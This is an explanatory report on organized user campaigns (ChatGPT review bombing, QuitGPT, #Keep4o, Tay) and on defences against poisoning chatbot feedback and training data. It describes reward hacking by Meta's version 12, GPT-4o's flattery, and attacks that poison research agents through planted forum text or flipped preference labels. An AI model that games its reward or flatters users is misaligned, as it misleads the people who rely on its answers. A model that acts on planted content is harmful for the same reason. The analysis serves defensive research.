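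Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12. A reward model based on users' conversations scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried version 12 on the public, use among active users fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to get higher scores from the reward model without giving answers people liked more. This is weaker evidence against thumbs ratings than the list of biases, because the reward came mainly from annotators' judgements. But predicted thumbs-ups had been rising from version 7 through version 12, so they apparently didn't help Meta foresee the problem. Meta afterwards treated a reward-model preference rate above 65% as a sign of trouble.

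Leaving thumbs ratings out of training would not end users' influence. In one test, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, so that it could not reward them. The chatbot's use of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer, because it imitated the earlier messages in the conversations it was training on. Organized users might affect a model's style by having many conversations in the style they want, provided the company selected those conversations for training.

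#### Spammers and the Gmail filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports of whether a message is spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account based on work against abuse at Google, reports at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" so that the filter would let similar ones through. Bursztein discusses these attempts alongside a 2017 review bomb, in which users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

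He does not say whether any of the four attempts worked. Spammers could send a message to their own account and see whether it reached the inbox, an advantage that a chatbot's users mostly lack. Someone who had spent a month rating a chatbot's answers could question the next version, but a changed answer might come from the ratings, new training text or chance.

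## Organized user campaigns aimed at AI products

Users have already organized to pressure AI companies, but the best-documented campaigns worked through publicly visible signals, such as cancelled subscriptions, download charts, hashtags and star ratings. The largest followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 and came with a wave of one-star reviews. The press covered the reviews widely, but they probably moved the app's score by less than a hundredth of a star.

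### ChatGPT and the Pentagon agreement

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the US Department of Defense after refusing to loosen its limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours later. OpenAI said the agreement kept similar limits, but critics doubted they would hold.

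Most news stories used figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews on Apple's App Store rose 775% that day and then doubled on Sunday, while five-star reviews fell by half. Claude climbed more than 20 places in under a week to become the top app on the US App Store. On Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

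#### From percentages to a count

A rise of 775% means 8.75 times as many reviews as the day before, but nobody can calculate the effect on a score without knowing the previous day's count. Lee gives one count, more than 5,000 one-star reviews on Monday 2 March, and says this was 480% more than on Sunday. The counts for the other days can be calculated by working backwards from these figures.

| Day | Change from the day before | One-star reviews |
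|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 February | not given | about 50 |
| Saturday 28 February | +775% | about 430 |
| Sunday 1 March | +100% | about 860 |
| Monday 2 March | +480% | just over 5,000 |

The three days of protest therefore produced about 6,300 one-star reviews, roughly a fiftieth of the number *Helldivers 2* received in the same length of time. App Pricing Lab's *ChatGPT* page, which draws on Apple's public data, shows a score of 4.8 from 6.1 million ratings in March 2026. By the formula in the first section, 6,300 one-star ratings would lower that score by about 0.004, and lowering it to 4.5 would have taken more than 520,000.

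The true number of one-star ratings was probably higher. Tech Dev Notes, another site that tracks apps, recorded about 149,000 new ratings for ChatGPT in one week that spring, or 21,000 a day. Only 50 one-star ratings among so many would be surprisingly few, so Lee's figures probably cover only written reviews, not ratings left without text. But even ten times as many one-star ratings would have lowered the score by only 0.04. The *ChatGPT* page on Apple's App Store still showed a score of 4.8 around June, by then from 8.3 million ratings.

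The same crowd could have visibly lowered the rating of a smaller app, such as Claude. Sensor Tower later listed about 294,000 US ratings for Claude, with a mean of 4.72. Adding 6,300 one-star ratings would lower the mean to about 4.64 and the displayed score from 4.7 to 4.6.

The uninstall figures have the same weakness as the review figures, and here Lee gives no count. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) opens by saying that the contract cost OpenAI millions of customers in a weekend, but supports this only with percentages. Lee's usage figures are less dramatic. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the weekend drop may have been routine.

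#### Did Apple remove any ratings?

Apple processed more than 1.3 billion App Store ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked nearly 195 million of them, about 15%, as fraudulent, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). There seem to be no reports that Apple removed any ratings or reviews from the protest against ChatGPT.

Outsiders would have had trouble noticing if Apple had deleted all 6,300 ratings, because its page rounds the number of ratings to the nearest hundred thousand and the public total could have stayed the same. When Google deleted eight million ratings of TikTok in 2020, the score rose by three stars, a change anyone could see.

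#### QuitGPT and people who were simply angry

An organized boycott of ChatGPT, called QuitGPT, was already under way when OpenAI signed the agreement. It began in early February 2026 and, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, spread through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to drop their subscriptions. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, the boycott's organizers say they started it because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports President Trump. They want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations and the company to prohibit anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

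QuitGPT's published totals are poor evidence of how many people left. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a forum post, gave the total as 700,000 and later as 1.2 million, a level reached by about 27 February. By 2 March the total was more than 1.5 million, but *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) explained that day that it included people who had only shared messages about the boycott. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* found four million on the campaign's site in June. That figure combined signatures, social media shares and app-use data, so someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app might be counted three times.

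The organizers also estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, a figure Psst.org has not verified. That would be about 0.4% of the more than 50 million subscribers OpenAI had just announced. At $20 a month each, the cancellations would have cost OpenAI about $4 million a month.

The timing suggests that QuitGPT was not the main cause of the one-star reviews. The campaign had been running for weeks and claimed over a million supporters, yet ChatGPT received only about 50 one-star reviews on the day before the surge. The news about the Pentagon agreement set off the surge overnight. In the interview, the organizers take credit for publicizing the agreement and for uninstalls and cancellations, but they don't mention reviews. Reddit users that weekend urged people to "Cancel and Delete" rather than rate the app.

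The fall in five-star reviews also suggests that something beyond a campaign was involved. People who post one star don't stop others from posting five, so the fall must have come from ordinary users being less pleased than usual or from fewer new users being asked for a rating. It also means there was no visible counter-bombing, perhaps because ChatGPT's admirers saw that its score was still 4.8 and felt no need to defend it.

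Even so, the surge was not entirely spontaneous. QuitGPT had spent a month telling people that leaving ChatGPT was a political act, and some people who heard the news on Saturday already knew what others were doing about it. In the first section's terms, most of the reviews were probably sincere and only slightly coordinated.

#### What OpenAI changed

Within three days, OpenAI conceded new wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which it announced in a 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The wording also covers personal information bought from commercial sources, which the earlier text had not mentioned. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that announcing the deal so fast "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

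The concession was real but narrow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that neither side had yet formally signed the new language. RANE's *OpenAI to amend deal with Pentagon amid backlash* (2026) pointed out that Altman mentioned no change on lethal autonomous weapons, the other main dispute. The political donations were not part of the contract. Game publishers facing similar campaigns also granted the demands that were easy to meet. The Pentagon said it had never intended mass surveillance, so it gave up little by agreeing to say so in the contract.

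An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, said the growth in one-star reviews forced OpenAI to do damage control. That is unlikely, because only about 1,300 of the reviews had arrived by the end of Sunday, and the other 5,000 came on the day of the concession. OpenAI was also under pressure from civil-liberties critics, and Altman had been trying to answer thousands of questions on X. The company could see cancellations hour by hour, and these probably worried it more than a review score that had not changed.

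#### How long it lasted

By about mid-March, ChatGPT was again the most downloaded app on the US App Store, with Claude second. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash short-lived. Uninstalls stayed high for longer. Futurism, citing Sensor Tower, reported that they were up 413% from a year earlier in March and 132% in April. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because an app with more users also has more uninstalls.

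The Pentagon dispute sped up a shift in chatbot use that was under way, which makes it harder to say how much the protest hurt OpenAI or helped Anthropic. According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT's share of daily US chatbot users had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Claude had entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl.

Calls to boycott have since broadened. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), published in September, argued that the public should boycott the whole technology because its developers have no serious plan for managing the risks. No single company could end such a boycott by changing a contract.

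### #Keep4o

Members of the #Keep4o campaign wanted OpenAI to keep one particular model, GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Some users had named their chatbot and wrote about its removal as a death, while others had built a business routine around how the model usually behaved and lost it without notice.

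Lai also asked why private disappointment had turned into a collective protest. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, against 14.9% of other posts. Among posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced", the figure was 52%, though there were only 31 of these. Lai suggests that people resist more when a company imposes a change than when it offers one. The evidence for this is thin, because both measures come from matching word lists against the same posts, and people who write "forced" may already like to argue about rights.

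*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by the demands they contained. The table covers the 27,560 posts with at least one demand, and a post could contain several.

| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
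| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 20% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve old versions or let people run them independently | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

These shares are approximate because Wu had checked the sorting of users' reasons on only 200 posts and had not yet checked the sorting of their demands. The background to the third row is that in September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users felt that OpenAI had given them the model back and then taken it away in the conversations that mattered most to them.

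#### A small and persistent group

The posts came from few people compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Those in Lai's collection came from 381 accounts, and those in Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged almost ten posts each. Wu's collection still drew 58 million views. Each account can rate a product only once, but a committed person can post under a hashtag many times, and journalists and executives see the volume of posts before they see the number of accounts.

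The campaign became more organized over time. In August 2025, people reacted to the same surprise on the same day and used the hashtag mainly to find one another. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a formal campaign, called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. Supporters circulated petitions, one of which, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked for a switch that would let subscribers use the old model indefinitely and showed 1,196 signatures. Posting on X reached its highest level of the period around the retirement date.

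OpenAI went ahead, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be as many as 900,000 people. The percentage is also based on all users, including people on free accounts who could no longer choose the model. Measured against 50 million subscribers, the share might be nearly 2%, which is still a small minority but far more people than ever posted under the hashtag.

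The opposite results in August and February are consistent with the first demand being easier to meet. In August OpenAI had only just stopped offering the model and could quickly restore it. Keeping it forever would have meant maintaining an old system for a shrinking group of users. Developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Wu notes that the company had released no fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT's users knew.

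#### Did the campaign change later models?

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it said that feedback from people who preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading it to improve their personality and add settings for how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should sound. If this is accurate, organized users helped change how a model talks to people who had never heard of them. But OpenAI had a reason to emphasize their influence, since it was telling the same users that it would remove the model they had asked to keep.

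#Keep4o faced no opposing crowd on a scale comparable to the one in the *Captain Marvel* ratings. Users who preferred GPT-5's cooler manner already had it, so they had little reason to post. A company that listens mainly to complaints will therefore hear only one side. The new settings partly avoid this problem because one user can choose more warmth without imposing it on everyone else.

GPT-4o may also have helped create its own supporters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Thumbs ratings may have helped make GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, though nobody has shown that this explains users' attachment to it. But if ratings make a model warmer, and warmth makes people campaign to keep it, then organized feedback depends partly on earlier ratings.

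### Tay and the Angus Steakhouse

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day users had it posting racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of Tay's worst messages were text that users had asked it to repeat, so they are not evidence that it had learned anything. Participants could see each success immediately in a public post, which helped them decide what to try next and gave others a reason to join in.

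In 2024, a group of Londoners on Reddit were tired of queuing behind tourists at a sandwich shop that influencers had made famous. According to CCM's *Fake Reviews to Fool AI* (2024), they began posting lavish praise for the Angus Steakhouse, which locals do not think much of, hoping that AI systems would send visitors there instead. The idea was reasonable, because Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts. The reviews were coordinated and insincere, but mostly meant as a joke. CCM gives no evidence that any AI system changed its recommendations.

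Later research suggests the method can work. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. These systems often return to the same few forum pages on a subject. In simulations that left the real web untouched, adding a short piece of praise to one such page was often enough to get an invented restaurant or product into the reports. After an early version of the study appeared, several online communities reported being targeted in this way and changed their moderation.

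This channel works without ratings or training. The system reads the planted text when somebody asks a question, so the effect can begin immediately and ends when a moderator deletes the post or the system stops reading it. Campaigners can check their progress by asking the question themselves. For a group that wants to change what AI says about one restaurant, planting text looks much more practical than pressing a thumbs button and waiting for the next model.

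### Campaigns through thumbs buttons

There is no evidence in any of these cases that people organized to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Wu describes collective action under #Keep4o in terms of petitions, community action and efforts to attract attention. QuitGPT's organizers talk about cancellations, social media, a rally at OpenAI's headquarters and a rave. A boycott also conflicts with a rating campaign, because people would have to keep using ChatGPT to rate its answers.

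This is weak evidence that no such campaign has happened, because outsiders would have little to notice. They can reconstruct the surge against ChatGPT's app because Apple publishes reviews and companies such as Sensor Tower count them, whereas a thumbs-down on a response goes only to the AI company. If an organizer made a public appeal, outsiders could read it but could not tell how many people had followed it, and an appeal in a private chat would leave no public trace.

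A change in the model would not show whether users had organized a campaign through the rating buttons. If #Keep4o's supporters had also given a thumbs-down to every cold answer from GPT-5, the next models would have become warmer. The next models did become warmer, but OpenAI credits "feedback" without saying whether it means posts on X, emails, surveys or ratings. The public record would therefore look the same with or without such a campaign.

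OpenAI might have missed the campaign if its members had given thumbs-down ratings instead of posting. If each post in Wu's collection had been a thumbs-down, there would have been about 257 a day. On a chatbot that handles a billion messages a day, with one in a thousand rated, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, that is about one rating in 4,000. The company could have found the group only by noticing that the same accounts kept objecting to the same thing, and sincere users who disliked GPT-5 but belonged to no campaign would have left the same pattern.

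A company that found such a campaign would have little reason to announce it, since others would learn that the buttons were worth attacking. Apple at least publishes a yearly total of the ratings it blocks, which shows the scale of the problem without revealing how it detects them. The public learned of the closest known precedent, the attacks on Gmail's spam filter, from an account based on work inside Google.

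## Whether rating-site defences would work for AI feedback

A company that found an organized campaign in its thumbs ratings could borrow the defences that Steam, Rotten Tomatoes and Community Notes already use. Unlike those sites, it can read the conversation behind each rating and has no public score that falls while it decides what to do. But it has to catch bad ratings before it trains on them.

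How well each defence would work depends on who is giving the ratings. The entries in this table are judgements, since there is no known campaign through thumbs buttons to test them against.

| Defence | One person with many accounts | Thousands of users in one week | A few hundred users over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified use, with a limit per account | Raises the cost | Almost no effect | Reduces what each can do |
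| Flagging surges | Works if the ratings come quickly | Works, but also flags sincere anger | Fails, though repeated accounts may stand out |
| Excluding a period | Works before training | Works before training, but loses sincere ratings | No clear period to exclude |
| Off-topic rulings | Easy to justify | Takes a side if the subject is contested | Takes a side if the subject is contested |
| Separate models for different groups | Limits the effect to one group | Limits the effect to one group | A small group's model is easy to capture |
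| Bridging | Fails if the accounts pose as both sides | Blocks a one-sided demand | Blocks a one-sided demand |

### Verified use

Requiring proof of purchase stops people from rating a product they have never used. The same rule would exclude almost nobody from rating a chatbot, because people can rate an answer only after asking for one. A stricter rule, such as counting only subscribers' ratings, would also exclude most honest users. On ChatGPT, it would have excluded about 17 of every 18 weekly users in early 2026.

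A limit on the number of ratings per account would be more useful. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues give a formula for the cost of rigging a leaderboard that also fits thumbs ratings. If an attacker needs N ratings and can give at most m from each account, the cost is

(N / m) × a + N × c + s,

where N / m is rounded up, a is the price of an account, c is the cost of giving one rating and s is the cost of preparing the attack. With no limit, one account could supply the 200 poisoned ratings that changed a small model's answers in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. With a limit of five, the attacker would need 40 accounts. At $3 each, the price of a phone number in the estimate for Community Notes, they would cost $120. That might deter a prankster but not a business that wants a chatbot to recommend its products.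 Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real users and avoid detection altogether.

Protesters don't need to pay, because two hundred volunteers could give one rating each and stay within any limit per person. They may also be among the product's most committed users, as many of those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were, so a test of loyalty would favour them.

### Flagging surges

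Suppose answers on a certain subject normally receive 1,000 ratings a day. If 10,000 more users each rate one of these answers on the same day, the total rises to 11,000, which would set off any alarm. Now suppose 300 users spread 10,000 ratings over 30 days and 100 subjects of that size. Each subject gets about three extra ratings a day, well within the variation of about 30 that chance alone causes in a daily count of 1,000. Over the month, each subject still receives 100 campaign ratings, which was enough to sway a small model in the test on false financial news.

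The slow campaign has a different weakness. The same accounts keep appearing, because each of the 300 users has to rate about one answer a day. Guo and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It looks for accounts that return whenever ratings look unusual. When they combined it with a check for accounts that act together, the chance of ranking a manipulator as more suspicious than an honest user rose to 0.874, from 0.750 for the better of the two checks alone. But the method needs some visible distortion in the ratings, and a very slow campaign might not produce any.

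An alarm also needs a record of normal ratings, which goes out of date whenever the company changes the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many people would have rated the answers differently even if nobody had organized anything. Guo and colleagues leave such changes outside their method and advise against scoring a period without a reliable record to compare it with. They also stress that an unusual pattern does not prove coordination or intent. Staff can use an alarm to decide where to look, as they do at Valve, but they still have to find out why people are angry.

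### Excluding a period

Before training, a company can exclude ratings more precisely than Steam does, by setting aside only those from certain days on one subject. It could also hold every new rating for a month before using it, to give staff time to look for campaigns.

However, waiting can make feedback less useful. Nie and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's character model, one on conversations with the latest model and one on conversations with earlier models. Among people who used the characters at all, engagement was 10.6% higher with the first version. A company also most needs to hear what users think in the days after a release, when a protest is most likely.

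If a company has already trained on suspect ratings, retraining may be fairly cheap. A company that kept the model from before the last stage of training can leave out those ratings and repeat only that stage. Han and colleagues ran that stage on a model with 70 billion parameters in one to two days, using 256 high-end processors.

The bigger difficulty is finding the problem in time. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reported that OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after three days. Millions of people had been able to notice that flattery, but a changed answer about one small business could go unnoticed for months. If Cursor released a new model every five hours and discovered a campaign after 30 days, it would have to go back 144 versions. Meta's models also learn from conversations with their predecessors, so a changed behaviour could pass to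 the next version even after staff had deleted the ratings.

### Off-topic rulings

Valve decides whether a protest is off-topic by asking whether the complaint would matter to future buyers. An AI company can apply a similar test to ratings of some chatbot answers. If thousands of people mark down a correct sum, or a program that does what the user asked, the company can discard their ratings without taking sides.

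There is no agreed test for how readily a chatbot should refuse requests, how warm it should sound or how it should discuss abortion. Suppose that 6,000 people prefer one way of handling a question and 4,000 prefer another, and the company discards the ratings of 3,000 of the 4,000 as part of a campaign. Support for the first way rises from 60% to 86%, so the company trains the model as if nearly everyone wanted it. Keeping the ratings would also skew the result if the campaign had made one side's share of raters much larger than its share of users. The company has to decide how much the group should count, and it cannot work that out from the ratings alone.

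A company can write down a standard in advance. OpenAI says it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and uses thumbs ratings to help teach models to apply them. Staff could discard ratings that conflict with the document, but any protest against its rules would then be off-topic by definition, much as Valve's ruling made complaints about copy protection off-topic.

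Meta found it hard to sort ratings in this way. Han and colleagues noticed that people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes penalized good refusals. Filtering out the examples responsible helped little. They eventually kept nearly all the ratings, including adversarial ones, and relied on a separate safety score to counteract them. With this approach, Meta doesn't have to judge every protest, but it still decides how much safety counts.

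### Separate models for different groups

Steam calculates separate review scores by language, so a protest in one language doesn't change the score everyone else sees. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that adapts to each user or group. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised more personalization, and it later added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If each person's ratings changed only that person's version, a campaign for blunter answers would affect only the people who joined it. People would have little reason to rate dishonestly, because they would get the worse answers themselves.

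Dividing users into groups gives less protection. A model for speakers of a small language would learn from few ratings, so a few hundred campaigners could determine what it learns. They might be able to join the group just by changing the language of their conversations.

Personalization also suits some behaviours better than others. A programmer who rewards code without security checks puts other people's data at risk. Tone seems safer to personalize, but a model that learns one user's taste for praise may flatter that user more than a shared model would.

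### Bridging

A bridging algorithm rewards approval from people who usually disagree, so it needs many people to rate the same thing. With a chatbot, usually only one person sees each answer, and that person seldom rates it.

An AI company would therefore have to show the same pairs of answers to many people, using questions it wrote or had permission to share. It would also need enough earlier ratings from each person to work out who usually disagrees with whom. If 10,000 pairs needed ten ratings each and each participant rated 20 pairs, the company would need 5,000 participants. A large company could manage that, but it would need an invited panel rather than a thumbs button.

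Results from Meta show that overlapping judgements are useful even without bridging. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample, then tested how often a reward model agreed with them. When they used one randomly chosen annotator's judgement for each pair, training raised the model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% at best, so they could hardly tell a trained model from an untrained one. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. But three annotators who follow the same guidelines may share a viewpoint, and bridging depends on agreement between people with different viewpoints.

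Bridging on Community Notes also has a safe fallback that a chatbot lacks. If the two sides disagree about a note, X doesn't show it, but a chatbot has to respond to a contested question, even if only by refusing. If no response wins approval from both sides, the company's default stays in place, and one side may already prefer it. A small group could also pose as both sides, as on X.

### Why a median resists extreme ratings

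A company can also reduce the power of extreme ratings by changing how it combines them. Suppose that 100 people rate an answer 4 out of 5, and 30 of them then switch to 1 in protest. The mean falls to

(70 × 4 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 3.1.

The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, stays at 4 because the middle ratings still come from the 70 people who did not switch. In this example, the protesters could not move it until half of the raters joined them.

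With 100 ratings, each switch from 4 to 1 lowers the mean by 0.03. The median depends only on how many ratings lie on each side of it, so exaggeration has no effect. If the median is 4, someone who thinks an answer deserves 3 cannot lower the median more by giving 1 than by giving 3.

The same property keeps a sincere minority from affecting the median. If 30 of the 100 people gave 1 because the answer had insulted them, the median would still be 4. The median is also unstable when opinion is evenly divided. With 49 ratings of 1 and 51 of 5, the median is 5. If two people switch from 5 to 1, the median drops to 1, while the mean moves only from 3.04 to 2.96. A campaign on a polarized question might therefore shift a median more than a mean.

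Medians work poorly for thumbs ratings because most answers receive at most one rating, and the median of up-or-down ratings is just the majority's choice. A company could instead use all of each person's ratings to estimate what that person values, then take the median of those estimates across people.

### Strategyproof learning from feedback

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method of this kind. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In their setup, k people, called labelers, compare pairs of answers. Each labeler's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the answers' features, which might include warmth or length. The goal is a model that maximizes the labelers' average satisfaction.

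Kleine Buening and colleagues prove by example that one dishonest labeler can ruin the result of an existing method. In their example, one labeler disagrees strongly with all the others and pretends to care a lot about a feature that matters to nobody. If the answers this labeler wants happen to have that feature, the method will favour them. In the worst case, average satisfaction falls almost to zero.

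Making a method fully strategyproof can do just as much harm. For any such method with k labelers, there are cases in which average satisfaction is at most 1/k of the best achievable, or 1% with 100 labelers. The proof treats the choice of a model as an election and applies a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be bad for nearly everyone. If the labelers largely agree, the loss can be much smaller.

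Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons, with a range of uncertainty.
2. Take the median of the labelers' weights, one feature at a time, for every set of weights within those ranges.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

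Let d be the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each labeler. The most that a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons would halve it. The loss in average satisfaction, compared with the best possible model, is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, slowly growing terms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the relevant answers. The first term arises because a median differs from a mean, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, and it grows with the number of labelers unless each makes many more comparisons. The two terms are equal when n = k³. Ten labelers would then need 1,000 comparisons each, which paid staff could do, but 100 labelers would need a million each. This formula is an upper limit on the loss, so the method might need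 far fewer comparisons in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues support it with proofs rather than experiments.

Most of the assumptions don't hold for chatbot feedback. The labelers must represent the wider population, but chatbot users decide for themselves whether to press a thumbs button. Someone other than the labelers must select the pairs they compare, and the pairs must be varied enough to reveal their preferences. Chatbot users write their own questions, which made the attack by Hillel and colleagues possible. The company must also be able to produce any combination of features, such as warmer answers of the same length.

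The guarantee covers only a labeler who lies alone, so a group that agrees beforehand on how to answer might still gain. The method is therefore better suited to keeping a small paid panel honest than to resisting a large coordinated campaign.

### Training that tolerates corrupted labels

Other researchers accept that some ratings will be wrong and try to limit the damage. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into two kinds. Some assume a particular pattern of errors, which may be unrealistic, while others prepare for the worst case and tend to be too cautious.

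A simple method of the first kind supposes that every preference has the same chance ε of being reversed. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the company will see a preference for A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 0.82, and a company that knows ε can work back to 0.9. This correction assumes that ratings are reversed at random, but a campaign chooses which ones to reverse. It might reverse nearly all of them on one subject and leave the rest alone. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a method in which the chance of a reversal varies from one example to the next, which is closer to what a campaign would do. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) lists malicious falsification, inattention and personal bias among the causes of bad labels.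 Its method is meant to correct for bad labels while also preventing needlessly long answers.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested a defence against deliberate attacks. They trained on 160,000 pairs of answers from a public collection, with the preference reversed by a simulated attacker in 30% of them (48,000). The defence calculates how far each pair could shift the training if someone had reversed it, which depends on how different the two answers are. It then removes the 48,000 pairs that could shift the training most, without trying to work out which pairs were actually reversed. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

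The table shows how far the trained model's choices were from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Which pairs the attacker reversed | No defence | Influential pairs removed | Influential pairs given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most influential ones | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Ones chosen to teach a particular behaviour | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

In the second row, all three versions also had a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Removing influential pairs reduced the difference by 88% against the first attack but only 9.3% against the second. The first attack suited the defence unusually well because the attacker and the defender both picked the most influential pairs. The second attack is closer to what a campaigner with a specific goal would do.

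The company also has to guess the largest number of ratings that could be corrupt. If it guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it guesses too high, it throws away good data. In tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than ordinary training when the attacker had reversed 20% to 30% of the preferences. At smaller shares, they could do worse. Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. A campaign against a large chatbot would probably supply far less than 20% of the chatbot's ratings, so this defence might do more harm than good.

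A method that tolerates a large share of corrupted ratings could still miss a narrow campaign, because Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings can matter more than their share. The model's answers on one small subject could change while its average behaviour stayed close to normal. Yang and colleagues mainly tested their defence on a simple model that represents each answer as 384 numbers, so it is not known how well it would protect a full chatbot.

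### What a company would lose by ignoring thumbs ratings

A company could avoid these problems by leaving thumbs ratings out of training, but it would lose some useful information. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said these ratings are often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

Ratings can also help a company predict how people will react to a new version. Han and colleagues compared their reward model's predictions with the hearts that ten versions of Meta's chatbot received in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect, so the company could reject an unpopular version before anyone used it. Ratings were also modestly linked to whether new users came back. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 7% lower when the share of their first-day answers with a thumbs-down was ten percentage points higher.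 For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher. These links don't show that better answers made people return, and a model that predicts hearts well may still measure quality poorly. The two versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

The main alternative to training on users' thumbs ratings is to pay trained annotators. Han and colleagues warn that annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. But Meta relied mainly on annotators for its character model, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long controlled tests. The loss from ignoring thumbs ratings in training therefore seems tolerable, at least for that product.

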